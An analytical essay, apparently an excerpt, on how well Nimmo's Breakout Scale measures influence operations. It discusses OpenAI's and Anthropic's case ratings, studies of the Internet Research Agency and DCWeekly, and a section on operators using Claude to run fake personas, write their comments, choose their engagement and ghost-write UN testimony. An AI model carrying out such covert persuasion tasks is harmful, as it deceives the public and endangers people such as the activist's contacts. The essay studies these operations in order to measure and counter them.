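Paid articles should probably be judged by whether they are labelled as advertising. A clearly marked advertisement is the operation's own distribution, while an unmarked article has the outlet's name behind it even if the outlet took money. The case for counting unpaid submissions is stronger when an editor has accepted them, as with most of the Bogus Bylines pieces, than when anybody can post. By this standard the Four for Sponsored Discontent is reasonable if the other articles didn't carry the same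 label as the one on Wapa, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

OpenAI also gave Sponsored Discontent a single rating, although its comments had failed and its articles had found publishers. Bogus Bylines had the same split in October 2026, and OpenAI rated the two parts separately. Separate ratings are better, but the two cases now look different in a list of ratings only because OpenAI changed how it reports them.

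### The International Burke Institute

The rating for the International Burke Institute (IBI) comes from OpenAI's report of August 25, 2026. Brandt repeats it in the Council on Foreign Relations article and calls the operation's reach modest, but doesn't rate the operation independently.

IBI's main product is an index that purportedly measures the sovereignty of nearly 200 countries and ranks Russia fourth. Its website lists hundreds of supposed experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to them and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute "strongly rejects" the allegations, which it had read about in *Le Monde*.

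OpenAI's reasons for the low Three are weak. The best sign of an audience was the number of people following the operation's Telegram channels, but only some of those channels posted about IBI, and only occasionally. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the followers were real or which of them had shared anything. Stop News got a Two in 2025 with a quarter of a million YouTube views, on the grounds that nobody had shared the videos. By that standard, an investigator would want to see somebody sharing IBI's material before rating it above Two.

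Yet the rating may be too low. In October, Šlerka (2026) reported in *International Burke Institute* that the index and several of the institute's studies had appeared in reputable media outlets and academic texts. If any of those outlets presented the index as genuine research, the operation meets the test for Category Four. OpenAI mentioned no such coverage in its August report. The operation could therefore be a Two, a Three or a Four, depending on how strict the investigator is about sharing and whether the rating dates from August or October.

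### Correcting a rating

A rating is easier to correct when investigators publish their reasons. OpenAI had said in 2024 that its Category Three rating for Stop News depended mainly on the "information partners", so when VIGINUM showed that the partnerships were fake, it was clear that the rating no longer stood. When OpenAI changed the rating, it gave the old category, the new one and the finding that led to the change.

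The same openness lets readers argue about the ratings of A2Z or Sponsored Discontent. A reader who thinks that paid articles shouldn't count can lower the Four rating without redoing the investigation. Readers can't do this for Bet Bot, because the messages are private and only OpenAI can see what the operators asked its models to write.

Corrections can also be slow and easy to miss. OpenAI published the revised Stop News rating about four months after VIGINUM's report, in a case study of the operators' return to ChatGPT. OpenAI might not have revisited the case if they had stayed away. Its page on the original operation still gives the rating as Category Three, with no note of the change.

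## Whether spread measures impact

The Breakout Scale mostly rates reach, meaning how far content travels and how many people could have seen it. Investigators can agree on how far an operation spread and still not know whether it affected what people believe or do. A rating is informative about that effect only to the extent that reach and effect are linked.

### The missing comparison

Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) argue in *Maps Without Destinations* that influence is the difference between what a population did after an operation and what it would probably have done otherwise. Impressions, shares, hashtags and the number of accounts involved describe what is circulating, but they don't show what would have happened without the operation. The authors compare this to cybersecurity, where nobody would confuse the number of data packets crossing a network with the damage an intrusion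 does to a business.

Several steps also separate seeing a post from acting on it. A person has to pay attention to the post, find it credible, and reconcile it with their loyalties. They must then believe that people like them would act on it, be able to act themselves, and accept the effort and risk involved. A campaign can lose most of its audience at any of these steps, and a view count measures only the initial exposure.

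Langlois-Berthelot and Janin discuss monitoring tools in general and never mention the Breakout Scale, so applying their argument to it is an inference, though it seems a fair one for Categories One to Five. But the scale is better than a simple view count because its ratings depend partly on who passes the content on. The research that Langlois-Berthelot and Janin review supports this approach. Since the 1940s, studies have found that the media influence people largely through intermediaries such as opinion leaders. However, the scale ranks amplifiers mainly by the new audiences they reach, so a pop star outranks a local newspaper even if readers trust the newspaper and fans ignore the star's politics.

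Category Six does consider what people do, but it doesn't require a comparison with what would have happened without the operation either. Sometimes that comparison is easy, since Pakistan would hardly have summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event if the event had never taken place. It is much harder to say what would have happened at the US Congress on January 6, 2021, if any one group of operators had kept quiet, because prominent Americans were making the same claims about the election.

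The argument also casts doubt on low ratings. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin think an operation often moves only a small group of people who are already close to acting, such as employees tempted to ignore an instruction or officials under pressure. Content that reaches only those people could do more than content that everyone sees. Their evidence comes from election campaigns. A review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, almost no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. Yet an experiment on 61 million Facebook users in 2010 found that messages could get people to vote, particularly when they came through friends. These findings make the idea plausible, but neither study examined a covert operation.

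### The Internet Research Agency's Twitter audience

The Internet Research Agency's work in 2016, which Nimmo put in Category Six, is an unusually good test of a high rating because researchers were surveying Twitter users at the time. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used a panel of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their account names. The panel answered questions in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then reported afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected eight months of posts from every account these people followed, about 1.2 billion posts in total, and identified those from accounts Twitter had linked to foreign operations.

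About 63 per cent of the panel had at least one of the Russian operation's posts in their feeds, which suggests a potential audience of about 32 million American users. Most of them didn't follow the fake accounts. The posts reached them mainly because ordinary users had retweeted them, and by election day retweets accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of exposure. This looks like a breakout in Nimmo's sense.

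One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian posts, and ten per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the operation mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway.

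Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers over time on eight policy issues, including the border wall with Mexico, and on ideology, how far apart the candidates seemed, and voting. They found no meaningful relationship between having Russian posts in one's feed and changes in any of these answers. They estimated that exposure changed the vote for Trump by minus 0.18 percentage points compared with no exposure, with a 90 per cent interval from minus 1.15 to plus 0.78. The top of that range is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, although Hillary Clinton would have needed to win other states too.

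The study's participants weren't assigned at random to receive the posts, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers could tell which posts might have appeared in a person's feed, but not which ones the person read. Because strong Republicans received most of the posts, the results provide little evidence about how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

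These findings don't show that the Six was wrong, because an operation gets a Six for prompting action or credibly threatening to, and the survey measured attitudes and votes. The survey also left out other platforms and the hacking and leaking behind DCLeaks, the other 2016 operation that Nimmo put in Category Six. But given the findings, the rating isn't good evidence that the Agency's tweets changed votes.

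Eady and colleagues suggest that the operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to distrust the election. If so, alarm about the operation's reach helped cause that distrust, and a careless report of a high rating could do the same.

### What experiments have shown

Other influence operations have changed what people think and do. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarises a review of 82 studies that compared people exposed to an operation with people who weren't. The best evidence concerned exposure to traditional mass media over four to thirty years and to social media over a few days. In Ukraine, for example, people who had repeatedly watched Russian-supported television seemed more likely to vote for pro-Russian candidates. On social media, some operations shifted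 political beliefs or made people more sceptical of vaccines.

This only loosely supports the scale's ranking of operations. It makes sense to worry when an operation reaches the mainstream media, but years of television are very different from a single article, which can be enough to put an operation in Category Four. Only 21 of the 82 studies dealt with social media, and none examined an operation across several platforms. The studies therefore can't show whether using several platforms instead of one makes an operation more effective, though using several is enough to move it from Category One to Category Two.

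Only one study in the review tested whether a foreign government had swayed voters in a democracy through social media. It found no effect. Like the work of Eady and colleagues, it examined the Internet Research Agency on Twitter, and two negative results about the same operator on the same platform are weak evidence that such operations generally fail.

Research on generative AI has added little evidence about effects outside the laboratory. According to a review by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), only nine of 86 papers claimed to measure impact. Those nine used surveys or one-off experiments to test, for instance, whether people could tell AI-generated content from human work or whether such content affected their memory.

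Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, came closer to real conditions by studying DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other sites. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant, which the researchers learned from instructions the operators had accidentally published. From 22,889 articles posted between April and November, they calculated that daily output after the change was 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the period before it. The range of topics also widened.

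The researchers then tested whether the articles had become less persuasive. In an online survey of American adults, they used ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. The final analysis included 880 people. Reading an article from either period substantially increased agreement with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from. AI had apparently let the operators publish much more without making the articles less convincing.

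However, the respondents weren't DCWeekly's real readers. They read the articles because the researchers asked them to, and gave their opinions straight afterwards. People in the Twitter study could scroll past a Russian post among a hundred others, and then had weeks or months to forget it. Someone's view of a specific claim about Ukraine is also probably easier to shift than their vote for president. These differences could explain why one study found persuasion and the other didn't.

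Very roughly, an operation's effect depends on how many people take in its content and how much the content changes each of them. The Breakout Scale gives a rough idea of the first, and the survey experiment measured the second for people who had read an article. One of DCWeekly's most successful stories falsely claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the claim, which would make it at least a Category Five moment under Nimmo's rules. Most of the site's thousands of other articles probably served to make it look like a real newspaper, so their number is a poor measure of its influence.

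### Operations that don't need to go viral

Some operators may not want their content to spread widely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the accounts' comments in the appropriate languages and wrote prompts for image generators. It also decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post.

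The Hacker News (2025) reports that the service ran at least four campaigns. Their themes included the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, energy security in Europe, cultural identity in Iran, and support for politicians in Kenya. The operators maintained a structured file on each persona to keep its behaviour consistent across platforms, and they instructed the accounts to respond with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots. The campaigns resembled the work of states, but Anthropic didn't confirm who was behind them.

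The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. None of their content went viral, and the operators seem to have preferred that, since the personas promoted moderate views and tried to maintain long-term contact. Under Nimmo's rules, the operation would be a Two, or a Three if several communities were sharing its content. Neither rating would measure whether people who had chatted with a persona for months had come to trust it.

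That is a gap in the scale, but the case doesn't show that the operation worked. "Engaged with" could mean that a fake account liked a stranger's post. The figure doesn't measure how many strangers replied, let alone changed their minds. A company that sells influence may also like long-term goals because its clients can't easily check whether it has met them.

Two examples in Anthropic's September 2026 report show how operations with small audiences can be dangerous. In one, an operator cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. This is closer to espionage than propaganda, but if just one contact gave away a name, the harm could be severe even if no post had spread. In the other, someone at a session of the UN Human Rights Council delivered testimony ghost-written with Claude. Such a session has a small audience, but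 the diplomats in it are much closer to a policy decision than most people on X.

The International Burke Institute may be a milder case. OpenAI thought it had reached relatively small audiences, but a sovereignty index can be useful to its makers without many followers. A few citations by journalists or academics could give the index a respectability that thousands of Telegram views would not.

### Proposals to count other things

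Anthropic concluded from its 2025 case that investigators needed to supplement the Breakout Scale with frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration". *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, responds to this need. It accepts that the scale works for operations that seek virality, and proposes a framework that also accounts for individual conversations between people and AI, community integration, and information inherent to AI models.

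Conversations matter because a chatbot can try to persuade one person at a time, in exchanges that nobody else sees or shares. The personas in Anthropic's case sought community integration, which an investigator might assess by looking at how long an account has belonged to a group and whether the group's real members treat it as one of their own. An account that spends a year becoming a trusted member of one Facebook group is still in Category One on the Breakout Scale.

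Propaganda that a model absorbs during training is the furthest from what the scale was built for. The model may repeat the claims to users who have never visited the site that published them, so a site with almost no human readers could have a large indirect audience. An investigator could stretch Nimmo's rules to count the chatbot as an amplifier, but would have trouble finding out how often it repeated the claims. Outsiders can put test questions to a model, but they can't see its answers to other users.

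The paper claims that its framework can accurately measure the impact of operations that the scale handles badly. Counting conversations or friendships would not be enough to measure impact. A persona with 500 friendly contacts has more opportunity to influence people than one with none, but an investigator wouldn't know what those contacts would have believed or done without the persona. The proposal usefully widens the search for influence, but by Langlois-Berthelot and Janin's standard it would also need a comparison with people the operation hadn't reached.

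### The case for a quick measure

Investigators usually don't have time to measure an operation's effect. Eady and colleagues published their results in January 2023, more than six years after the election, and relied on a survey that had begun months before the vote. Nimmo designed the scale for people who don't have that much time or that kind of survey.

Langlois-Berthelot and Janin recognise that controlled experiments are rarely possible during a live operation. They suggest simulating a population, estimating how it would have behaved without the operation, and comparing that with different scenarios. This could eventually help, but they present no results and say that analysts would first have to test such models on past crises. Langlois-Berthelot also works on simulation, and so has a professional interest in the approach. For now, a simulation would require assumptions about whom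 people trust and how close they are to acting, and two investigators could easily choose different ones, whereas if they disagree about a few retweets, they can both look at the retweets.

The other established frameworks don't solve the problem either. Under several of the six that EU DisinfoLab compared, analysts should consider changes in beliefs or behaviour, but the frameworks don't include a way to measure them. EU DisinfoLab distinguishes "effective impact", meaning actions or changes of attitude linked to a false story, from "potential impact", which analysts infer from traces such as shares and spread across platforms. Establishing effective impact often requires research on human subjects, and most frameworks don't clearly separate it from potential impact.

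EU DisinfoLab's own Impact-Risk Index scores single hoaxes. It was the only other framework of the six that EU DisinfoLab found to give clear, actionable guidance. The index considers how many people viewed a hoax and engaged with it, how many platforms and languages it appeared in, and its format. It also considers whether the media or public figures picked it up, whether habitual spreaders of disinformation were involved, and whether it called for action or had consequences offline. The latest version also covers AI-generated personas and deepfakes. Because the index counts views, the most popular Stop News video on TikTok would score something for its audience even if nobody shared it. This makes the index more sensitive to platforms that recommend content to strangers. It still mainly measures reach, so a hoax that many people saw but nobody believed could score high.

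A quick measure helps set priorities only if it puts operations in roughly the right order. An investigator who takes the higher category first will usually choose well if effect usually increases with reach. But if effect depends more on small groups who are close to acting, the same investigator might spend a week on a popular hashtag while someone impersonates an activist in private messages. A credible threat made to a small audience would put an operation in Category Six, but a network of friendly personas may never make one. To find out how often the scale gets the order wrong, researchers would have to rate a range of operations and then measure the effect of each, which none of the studies above did.
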